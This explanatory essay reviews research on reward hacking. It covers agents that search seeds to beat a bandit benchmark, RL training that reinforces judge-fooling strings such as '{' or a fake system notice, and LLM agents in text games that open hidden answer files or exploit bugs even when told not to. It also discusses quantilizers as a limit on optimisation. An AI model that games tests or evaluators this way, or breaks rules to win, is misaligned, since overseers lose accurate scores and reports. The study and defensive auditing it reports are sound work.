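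Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe two agents that avoided this learning. They had to write a program for a bandit test that generated its random numbers from a seed, which appeared as a visible setting. One agent simply wrote the seed 42 into its program. The other found the seed by search:

1. It tried about 200,000 seeds and generated the first context that each would produce.
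2. It looked for a context that matched the real one to within 10^−12.
3. It used the matching seed to regenerate the hidden parameters.
4. It then calculated the best arm in every round.

This raised the score from about 0.4, typical of a genuine learning program, to a perfect 1.0.

A match that close is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the context were a single number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that any of 200,000 wrong seeds would match it that closely would be about 1 in 2.5 million. But the search depended on the seed being easy to find. It covered only about one in 21,000 of all 32-bit seeds, so it would almost certainly have missed one drawn at random from that range.

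The researchers built this case as a probe, so it shows that an agent can recover a seed but not how often agents do. The task came from MLS-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems. In 139 ordinary runs on a smaller version of that benchmark, the researchers found no misleading scores. Their wider audit found 352 runs with misleading scores, of which 303 relied on published answers and only 7 exploited a pattern in how the test was generated.

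Seven may be an undercount, because Shao and colleagues consider these exploits the hardest to detect. Their auditing method, HackDetect, asks a language model to check whether an agent used a shortcut and received credit for it. The bandit program opened no private files and looked like a good learning algorithm. The main clue was that it created about 200,000 random-number generators.

An agent may also ignore a seed that it could exploit. In another task that Shao and colleagues audited, the judge timed a program sorting 50 million numbers and used the same numbers in all five trials. A program could have saved the answer from the first trial and returned it in the rest, but the agent wrote a genuine sorting program.

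### Atari games without chance

Researchers had encountered a simpler version of this problem in Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. In the software that researchers used to run its games, each game always started in the same state, and the same joystick movements always led to the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of movements, without looking at the screen.

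Machado, Bellemare and colleagues used a program called the Brute to measure how well this worked in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). The Brute records every sequence of moves it has tried, repeats the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

"Sticky actions" are a remedy for agents that memorise sequences of actions. At each step, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the player's previous action instead of using the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.3%. A player who watches the screen can adjust, and a new action arrives a third of a step late on average.

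The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from the screen image. These are the average scores after 50 million frames of play:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
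| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute outscored DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%.

Other researchers had tried making the player wait a random number of frames, up to 30, before the game began. This defeats a single memorised sequence, but the game is fully predictable after the wait, and Machado and colleagues report that programs like the Brute still do well. In Freeway, the wait has no effect.

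Replacing some actions with random ones adds chance throughout the game, but it can make good players fail. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one random move can send it over the edge. With sticky actions, a careful player can let go of the joystick before reaching the edge, and the last move will probably have stopped repeating by then.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) adopted the 25% setting for all its experiments. But *First return, then explore* (2020) noted that many recent papers still used random waits, and tested its own method with both.

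### Go-Explore: using a predictable game for practice

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of the same name for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player may need hundreds of precise actions to reach the next reward. Go-Explore deliberately takes advantage of the game's predictability during training.

Most learning programs explore by adding random moves to what they already do. This makes it hard to return to a distant place and continue from there. If a route takes 200 precise actions and each has a 5% chance of going wrong, the program completes the route about once in 28,000 attempts.

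Go-Explore avoids this by saving the state of the game, much as a person might save a video game before a difficult jump. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks a saved situation, favouring those that seem promising, such as ones it has rarely visited.
2. It restores the game to exactly that state.
3. It makes up to 100 random moves, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action each time.
4. It saves any new situation it reaches, along with the actions that led there. If it has found a better route to an old situation, it replaces the old route.

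The program keeps the collection manageable by shrinking each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels and treating matching images as the same situation. This first phase needs no neural network.

The result is a list of actions that works only if nothing changes. In the second phase, the researchers train a network on the best routes while adding random waits and sticky actions. The network starts near the end of a route and learns to finish from there. The starting point then moves back in small steps until the network can play the whole route. Training succeeded in only 40% of attempts with one example route, but in all five attempts with ten routes.

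The trained networks averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge in tests with both kinds of randomness, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier methods. Each run's best network might have been chosen because of a lucky score, so the researchers retested it and reported only the new score.

Whether this comparison is fair depends on what the game is meant to test. Most of the earlier programs were trained with randomness throughout, while Go-Explore was trained with it only in the second phase. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that for many uses, such as a rescue robot trained in a simulator, only the reliability of the finished policy matters. They accept that some agents have to learn in the real world, where nobody can restore an earlier state, and propose separate benchmarks for the two situations.

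Restoring saved states also made it easy to find a bug in the game. After a certain sequence of actions, the player can stay in a treasure room indefinitely and collect gems worth 1,000 points each. The highest-scoring route used this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level. The researchers excluded those routes from the second phase so that the bug would not inflate the scores.

### Choosing a program's own seed in Phantom Go

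A program can also benefit from choosing the seed for its own random decisions. *Learning opening books in partially observable games* (Cazenave, Liu and colleagues, 2016) applies this to Phantom Go, a form of Go in which players cannot see each other's stones. Its program, Golois, guesses where the hidden stones might be, plays thousands of random games from those guesses and chooses the move with the best average result.

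With a fixed seed, Golois always responds to the same events in the same way, so each seed gives a slightly different player. The BestSeed method uses a tournament to find a strong seed. In the main experiment, the researchers played 380 seeds as Black against 380 as White, 144,400 games in all, and kept the seed with the most wins for each colour. They attribute most of the improvement to better opening moves.

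Always using the same seed makes the program predictable, so the researchers also tried a mixed strategy. They treated the tournament results as a game in which each player chooses a seed, and calculated the Nash equilibrium. The program then draws its seed at random using the equilibrium probabilities. The table shows how often each version beat the original program and an opponent that could try 16 random seeds for each colour and use whichever worked best.

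| Board | BestSeed against original | Mixed seeds against original | BestSeed against best of 16 | Mixed seeds against best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 70.7% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 41.3% |
| 7 × 7 | 66.5% | 58.3% | 0.1% | 41.1% |
| 9 × 9 | 54.4% | 51.9% | 0.1% | 41.6% |

BestSeed is a legitimate way to improve a program because its advantage carries over to new games. It won most of its test games against the original program, which used seeds that had not appeared in the tournament. By contrast, the robot's controller did well only on the course the agent had fitted it to. Cazenave and colleagues suggest making BestSeed harder to exploit by randomly rotating or reflecting the board, which would give it eight versions of each opening.

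### What each remedy stops

The ways of preventing seed exploits address different weaknesses:

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the seed | Reading it from the test's settings | An agent guesses it, or fits its program to it through repeated scores |
| Use many seeds | Fitting a program to a single course | An agent predicts each course from a known or easily guessed seed |
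| Draw seeds from a cryptographic source | Finding the seed by trying likely numbers | The judge reuses the seed, so an agent can still fit its program to it |
| Add randomness to the environment | Replaying memorised actions | An agent predicts the added randomness from its seed |

*EdgeBench* combines the first two remedies by using hidden seeds, and it also limits submissions, which gives an agent fewer scores to learn from. For the bandit task, Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a cryptographic source. A language model would be a poor source of seeds, since some models strongly favour particular numbers, including 42.

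A long, unpredictable seed is not enough if someone can predict a generator's later numbers from its earlier ones. If the toy generator used 100-digit numbers, it would have far too many seeds to search, but anyone who saw one number could still calculate the next. Cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this, but they also need long seeds, because an attacker can search all 32-bit seeds for any generator.

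Sticky actions have a similar limitation. A computer normally uses a pseudo-random generator to determine when to repeat an action. If the judge restarts that generator with the same seed each time, the repeats happen at the same moments and a memorised sequence can work again.

Using new seeds for every submission prevents this kind of fitting, but it also makes scores vary by luck. If an agent's best score is the one that counts, the agent can resubmit until it gets an easy test, as the NetHack agent did. Scoring one final program on new seeds avoids both problems.

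Even perfect random numbers do not protect a test that arranges its data predictably. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which a program had to work out which variables in a dataset influenced which others. The test always listed causes before their effects, and a program that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables would have prevented this, but changing the seed would not.

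Designers still have good reasons to make tests repeatable. In *StoreBench* (2026), agents run a simulated store, and replaying the same actions reproduces its accounts byte for byte, so a reviewer can check exactly how an agent earned its score. A judge can draw a secret seed after the agent submits its final program, then publish the seed with the result so that reviewers can replay the test. The agent gains nothing from the seed as long as the judge never reuses it.

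## Reinforcement learning: how a loophole found by chance becomes a learned strategy

An agent that resubmits a program until a run happens to do well raises its score, but its underlying model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, each reward also changes the policy, so an exploit first found by chance can become the agent's normal behaviour.

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. They expected it to learn to finish races. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it averaged 20% more points than human players.

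An agent can learn such a strategy without any plan to cheat, by repeating four steps:

1. The policy makes varied attempts, because it draws its actions or words at random.
2. The evaluator scores them, and sometimes gives a high score to an attempt that exploits a flaw.
3. The update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The new policy produces the exploit more often, so the exploit earns more reward in the next round.

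Evolved circuits and creatures found loopholes through a similar cycle, but reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of one policy instead of breeding a population.

### Why a lone success gets a large push

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem, gives each answer an advantage:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

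Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and a judge gives 1 point to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. If the judge accepts only one, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or 2.47.

| Answers accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
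|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

On a hard problem, often only one answer in a group is accepted. The large push for that answer is useful if it is a rare correct solution, but a wrong answer that the judge accepted by mistake gets the same push.

Even a poor attempt is reinforced if it scores better than the others in its group. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that learned to make slides with GRPO. One of its tools, for reviewing the slides, always reported success, and every successful step earned 0.01 points. After about 300 training steps the agent was increasingly calling this tool instead of making slides, and by step 500 it used nothing else. Meanwhile, its average reward rose from about −1 towards 0, so the training curve looked like progress. The researchers also blame the lack of any penalty for drifting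 away from the original model.

Other training methods can reinforce loopholes too. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reward a model can still get when its reasoning is cut short, since a model with a shortcut needs little reasoning. The measure rose sharply when a 3-billion-parameter model began exploiting a loophole, under both GRPO and a related method, RLOO.

### How often an exploit earns a reward

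An exploit can spread only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) combines these two conditions in a quantity called exposure. Exposure is the policy's propensity to produce a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer (the judge's false-positive rate). Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

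With 256 answers per step, a propensity of 1% and an acceptance rate of 80%, the policy gets about two rewarded exploits per step. With a propensity of 0.1%, it gets about one every five steps. Luck matters much more in the second case, where the chance of getting no rewarded exploits in the first ten steps is 13%, compared with about one in a billion in the first.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which loophole a policy will exploit first. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A second language model acted as the judge, comparing each answer with the correct one and supplying the only reward. Earlier research had shown that language-model judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The team measured how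 often each of seven judges accepted 14 patterns of this kind on 471 problems.

The policy almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 answers), so the researchers trained it to produce them more often. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with the patterns. Each pattern took up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy to separate the effect of how often a pattern appeared from the effect of how easily it fooled a judge.

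They then ran 300 steps of GRPO in each of 36 main runs. They counted a pattern as exploited when its accepted wrong answers, as a share of all test answers, had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems or the three control runs without planted patterns.

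In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two. In the main runs, no pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step was exploited.

The false-positive rate alone was still informative. The researchers measured how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937 and propensity 0.847. The 12 successful predictions are not fully independent, because those runs started from only three versions of the policy.

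### Two patterns in competition

Six further runs provide a cleaner test. In each, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure would disagree with one of the simpler predictions, and recorded the predicted winner before training. These are two of the runs:

| Run and pattern | Propensity | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per step | Exploited |
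|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | From step 60 |
| A: claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B: claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | From step 60 |
| B: fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure was enough to identify the winning pattern in all six runs. Someone who looked only at the judge would have picked the wrong pattern in run A, as would someone who looked only at the policy in run B.

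It also gave a rough idea of the timing. In the main runs, halving a pattern's exposure roughly doubled the number of steps before exploitation. According to the fitted trend, a pattern with two rewards per step takes hold after about 135 steps, while one with 0.2 would need more than 1,400, far beyond the length of these runs. The margin of error is wide, and exploitation in the six two-pattern runs came earlier than the central predictions.

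The first exploit does not always last. In one run, the policy started exploiting "{" at step 40, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. Later, "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, overtook it. Once "{" filled most groups, the average reward was close to 0.69, so a pattern that the judge accepted more often had a positive advantage on average. The switch can happen only if the policy still occasionally produces the second pattern.

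### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The researchers classed a problem as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

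To spread, an exploit also has to earn more reward than the policy's ordinary answers. A string that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns much more than an honest attempt at a hard problem. On an easy problem it earns slightly less, so training would tend to remove it. This explains why some patterns on easy problems never spread, even though they started with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, which could account for some of the difference.

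All of this evidence comes from one small policy and 14 known patterns. It shows which planted loophole grows first, but not how often ordinary training produces one. In the controls, which had no planting, none of the 14 patterns took hold within 300 steps.

### Ten seeds, three outcomes

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end differently. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times on short programming problems. The model could see only one of the tests for each problem. It earned 1 point for passing that test, minus a small penalty for long programs. After 120 training steps, the researchers tested each of the ten trained models on 60 new problems.

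| Researchers' label | Runs | Passed visible test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90% to 100% | 1.7% |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Alive and honest | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

The seven hacking runs had learned to pass the visible test without solving the problem. The run labelled "alive and honest" passed the visible test on five problems and all the tests on none. It got the label because the gap between those two rates was small, and Jiang and colleagues say they do not use the label to claim honesty in any deeper sense. None of the ten runs learned to write correct programs reliably.

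The researchers repeated the ten runs with a penalty from a classifier that estimated from the model's internal states whether it had cheated. Seven runs were then labelled "alive and honest" and passed all the tests on 23% to 45% of problems, while two still hacked and one collapsed.

Penalties can also cause collapse. In another experiment, the researchers continued ten runs of a larger model under a similar penalty until step 360. The average share of attempts that contained no program rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% by the end, though one run ended at only 20%. The classifier had also been giving high cheating scores to honest programs, so writing nothing could be the safer choice.

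Luck matters less when an exploit is common from the start. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the judge initially accepted 69.5% of answers, although only 30.5% were correct. After GRPO on 320 answers, it accepted 99.4%, and only 2.2% were correct. All five seeds moved in the same direction. Accepted wrong answers already made up 39% of the total before training, so no run had to find the exploit by chance.

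*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which tests a method for preventing reward hacking, adds two cautions about single runs. Small variations in the training software can change the result even when the seed is fixed. A run may also show no reward hacking simply because the agent learned too little to get a chance to hack.

### Agents that exploited a game's own randomness

An environment's random events can also become part of a learned exploit. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent left the first house and then stayed in the starting town. Moving water, flowers and wandering characters there kept producing new screens, so staying earned rewards more easily than travelling. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

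*Motif* (2023) describes a more elaborate exploit in NetHack, the dungeon game from the variance-raising case. The agent received the environment's reward for a task and an extra reward based on a language model's preferences about events in the game. One task was to find the Oracle, a character some way down in the dungeon. The environment counted the task as complete when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the player.

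In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as another creature chosen at random. The agent learned to eat the remains of a monster that causes hallucinations, then stay near another monster without fighting until that monster looked like the Oracle. It could complete the task this way without finding the real Oracle.

This can take many turns, because NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster. If the game chose evenly among 400 appearances each turn, a given monster would have about a 22% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in 100 turns. The agent had to survive long enough to find the right food and then wait.

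The extra reward may have made that possible. Agents trained on it alone learned to survive longer and kill more monsters, which the researchers considered close to how a human plays. They call the problem "misalignment by composition" because the exploit appeared when they combined this reward with the task reward, and checking each reward separately would not have revealed it.

### Repeating a hack without further training

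A model whose parameters never change can also keep using a loophole if it remembers what worked. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and automatically recorded when an agent used one. In Wordle, where the agent has to guess a five-letter word, they hid a file containing the answer among other files the agent could open.

Three models, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 series of ten games, with all the earlier games in memory. They often played several games before first opening the answer file. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always did so again in later games.

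Some of this pattern could arise without memory. If half the series were prone to hacking in every game and the other half never hacked, a first hack would still predict later ones. But the models' written reasoning is direct evidence that they reused earlier methods. In one game, Gemini referred to the file it had decrypted in the previous game and set out to test whether the same approach would work again.

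### Finding a loophole by reasoning

Chance discovery describes a small model that occasionally writes "{" better than it describes an agent that reads the source code, notices a bug and plans how to use it. In a version of Wordle with only two guesses, one model found that the program filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It then reasoned that a one-letter guess would reveal the rest. Random sampling may have affected whether the model opened the code, but the exploit came from understanding what the code did.

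The reasoning can also be selective. In another game, Gemini rejected the short-guess trick because it broke the rules, then started looking for where the game stored the secret word.

Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more often as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. This resembles the result for hard mathematics problems, where difficulty increased the effect of each reward on the policy. But no training took place during the games, so the models must have responded to the difficulty itself or had more occasion to search for help.

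Models hacked less when the answer file was harder to find or when they were told not to cheat, but some still hacked when explicitly forbidden to. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under pressure.

A model's behaviour with one loophole also did not predict its behaviour with another. In a wider test of 12 models, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of its series of games. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60% of series, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

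These figures are an imperfect measure of intent, because the prompts for the wider test did not forbid opening other files and an agent might read one while exploring. The written reasoning is stronger evidence where it acknowledged a rule before the model broke it. Roth and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that OpenAI's o3 used reward hacking in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks.

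Reasoning can help a model find a loophole that training then reinforces. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes how some coding agents, during training, searched a project's Git history, the record of its earlier and later versions, and found the commit containing the reference solution. A model that understands Git is far more likely to try this than one issuing random commands. If the evaluator rewards the copied solution, training makes the same search more likely next time, just as it does for a lucky string.

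### Checking for loopholes before training

The exposure experiments suggest an audit. A developer gives the judge a list of suspicious answers and measures how many it accepts, then samples the starting policy to measure how often it produces them, which is their propensity. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each propensity estimate, equal to about 5% of the answers in one training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to about 0.19 rewards per step. The pattern could still matter in a much longer run.

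A judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this audit. One judge in the study was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was built from. But the more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on only 13%. The policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge with all three random seeds and the original model with only one.

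Newer and larger judges are not necessarily safer either. A Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters accepted "{" on 85% of problems but rejected almost everything else on the list. A smaller Qwen3.8 model accepted no pattern on more than 1.5% of problems. The most resistant judge that the team used in training had only half a billion parameters, and no policy exploited it. Its developers had built it specifically to check answers.

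Blocking one loophole may only lead the policy to exploit another. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same loophole as before. In the other two they blocked the loophole that the policy had originally exploited, and it exploited a different one after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Predictions based on exposure, recorded in advance, were right in three of the four runs.

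The data used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also needs checking. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, *Countdown-Code*, in which cheating examples made up only 1% of that data, but this was enough for the cheating to reappear during reinforcement learning.

An audit of this kind can rank only the loopholes on its list. A capable agent may work out a new one from files or tools it first encounters during training, and it may become more likely to use that loophole when a task gets difficult. A developer can estimate some of this before training by running the starting model in the real training environment, with planted loopholes like those in the text games, and recording which ones it uses.

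## Quantilizers: limiting optimisation by choosing at random

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage from loopholes that an audit misses. Her paper *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent that picks at random from the higher-scoring part of a set of ordinary actions, instead of taking the highest-scoring action it can find.

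MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market. If the agent maximises its winnings, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Human traders rarely cause crashes, so an agent that chooses among the more profitable things traders do probably won't cause one either.

### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a proxy score, a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action. The agent then follows three steps:

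1. It ranks the actions by proxy score.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has kept make up a share q of the base distribution's probability. If the last action would take the total past q, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
3. It divides the kept probabilities by q, so that they add up to 100%, and draws one action.

With q = 100%, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximiser that can choose any action the base distribution allows.

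Suppose an agent runs a help desk, and its score is the number of tickets it closes in a day. The base distribution is how often the human staff take each action. For simplicity, the score equals the true value of every action except closing all the tickets unread.

| Action | Staff choose it | Score | True value | Quantilizer chooses it (q = 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close every ticket unread | 1% | 100 | −100 | 5% |
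| Fix a fault behind many tickets | 4% | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| Publish an answer to a common question | 5% | 32 | 32 | 25% |
| Group similar tickets | 10% | 28 | 28 | 50% |
| Answer tickets in order | 25% | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Answer urgent tickets first | 20% | 18 | 18 | 0% |
| Phone each customer | 15% | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Pass hard tickets to a colleague | 10% | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Tidy old records | 6% | 5 | 5 | 0% |
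| Attend a training course | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A maximiser closes every ticket unread, every day. The quantilizer does so on one day in 20, and the average true value of its choices is 25, compared with 16.5 for the staff. The result depends heavily on q:

| q | Closes tickets unread | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| 45% | 2% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 20% | 5% | 35 | 25 |
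| 10% | 10% | 42 | 22 |
| 5% | 20% | 52 | 12 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | −100 |

### Why harm grows by at most 1/q

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer keeps at most all of an action's probability and divides it by q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

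expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution) / q

If one base action in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%, the quantilizer's chance of choosing a catastrophic action is at most one in 10,000. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are catastrophic, or why.

No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action, so every rule with the guarantee must stay within this limit for each action. To get the highest expected score within the limit, a rule must do what the quantilizer does: start with the top-ranked action and work down, making each action as likely as the limit allows until the probabilities add up to 1.

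The cap is also why the agent has to choose at random. A fixed choice gives one action a probability of 100%, so if that action has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution, it becomes a million times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very likely fine, even if nobody can be sure about any particular one.

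The averaging argument against random choice assumes that the agent can calculate each action's true expected value, so it does not apply here. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor assumes only that the score is fairly accurate on average over the base distribution. She shows that a quantilizer is the rule that does best if the true values are the worst ones consistent with that assumption. As with randomised algorithms, chance helps because the designer is planning for the worst case.

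### The same limit for best-of-N

A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing n candidates from the base distribution, keeping the m with the highest scores and picking one of those at random. An output with base probability p appears n × p times on average among the candidates, and the program picks each copy with probability at most 1/m. The output's final probability is therefore at most p × n/m.

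Setting n = N and m = 1 gives best-of-N, with its limit of an N-fold increase. With 100 candidates, the worst-case limit is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1%. But in 37% of searches, all 100 candidates fall outside the model's top 1%, so best-of-100 has to return one from below that level. Drawing 10,000 candidates and choosing at random among the best 100 gives a higher average score under the same limit, but takes 100 times as many samples.

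The limit guarantees little when N is large or when the model often produces harmful outputs. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common arrangement in which a safety filter rejects some candidates and a reward model picks the best of the rest. If 1% of the model's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter anyway and outscore every safe output, then by the coverage formula a search over 100 candidates returns an unsafe output 63% of the time.

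The filter can be very accurate on average and still fail in this way, because the failure depends on how the unsafe outputs that pass compare with the safe ones at the very top of the reward scale. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues separated the chance that an unsafe output passes the filter from the chance that it then outranks every safe one. The second chance grew with the number of candidates and drove the increase in unsafe results. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related result, that large searches can exploit a reward model's errors on answers the base model rarely gives.

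The limit also depends on independent draws from a fixed model. AlphaEvolve builds new candidates from earlier high-scoring ones, so each round can further multiply the probability of an outcome. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and a cap relative to the new model does not limit how far that model has moved from the old one.

### The base distribution has to be safe

If 2% of the actions in the base distribution are harmful, a quantilizer with q = 1% may choose a harmful one every time. Its safety therefore depends on a trustworthy base distribution.

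Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests using a language model trained on human writing, with a prompt asking how a good person would do the task. But the model may write as somebody who believes they are good but isn't. With a small enough q, it may write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good person.

A more basic problem is that a model predicting a trusted person only approximates that person. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that keeping an advanced agent close to such a model does not reliably control it. One reason to expect trouble is that a predictor with limited data can't rule out everything the person would never do. If it gives such an action a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 1% may take it one time in 100. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show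 the exact failure they describe, but their experiment with a language model suggested that the problem could matter in practice. They propose a different principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The proof also counts harms without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unforeseen benefit of 100 and the other half an unforeseen harm of 100. People who choose ordinary actions break even on average. If the score happens to rank the harmful half highest, a quantilizer with q = 50% loses 100 every time. According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

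In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when the guarantee holds. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, a quantilizer offers the best guaranteed performance. If hidden costs have a limit but benefits do not, either pure imitation or pure maximisation offers a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation offers any guarantee.

### Harm that builds up over many choices

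A one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe is small for a single decision, but an agent that makes 10,000 such decisions has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 1% if it sampled from the base distribution.

Separate choices can also combine to produce a result that no single choice would. Suppose an agent writes a message one word at a time and uses q = 50% for each word. No word becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular 20-word message can become 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. If the base model would write a dangerous message once in a billion attempts, the agent might write it once in a thousand.

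One remedy is to rank complete messages or plans and apply q once. The harm of the whole plan is then at most 1/q times the base distribution's, however many steps it has. But this gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps whose scores follow bell curves. Applying q = 1% at every step raises the average score per step by 2.7 standard deviations, but applying it once to the whole plan raises it by only 0.27, because good and bad steps within a plan largely cancel out.

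### When useful actions are as rare as harmful ones

Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is about as dangerous as it is powerful. A single action sampled from what a good person might do is very unlikely to lead to a world takeover or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. If people would find the solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q close to one in a million to find it reliably. At that q, the limit on risk permits an equally rare catastrophe to happen every time.

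A smaller q also brings diminishing returns. For scores that follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.7, and the top 0.1% average 3.4. Each step multiplies both the permitted harm and the number of samples the program needs by ten. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a larger model.

A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no human-like starting point, when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. On the help desk, for example, the agent outperforms the staff at any q from 10% to 45%.

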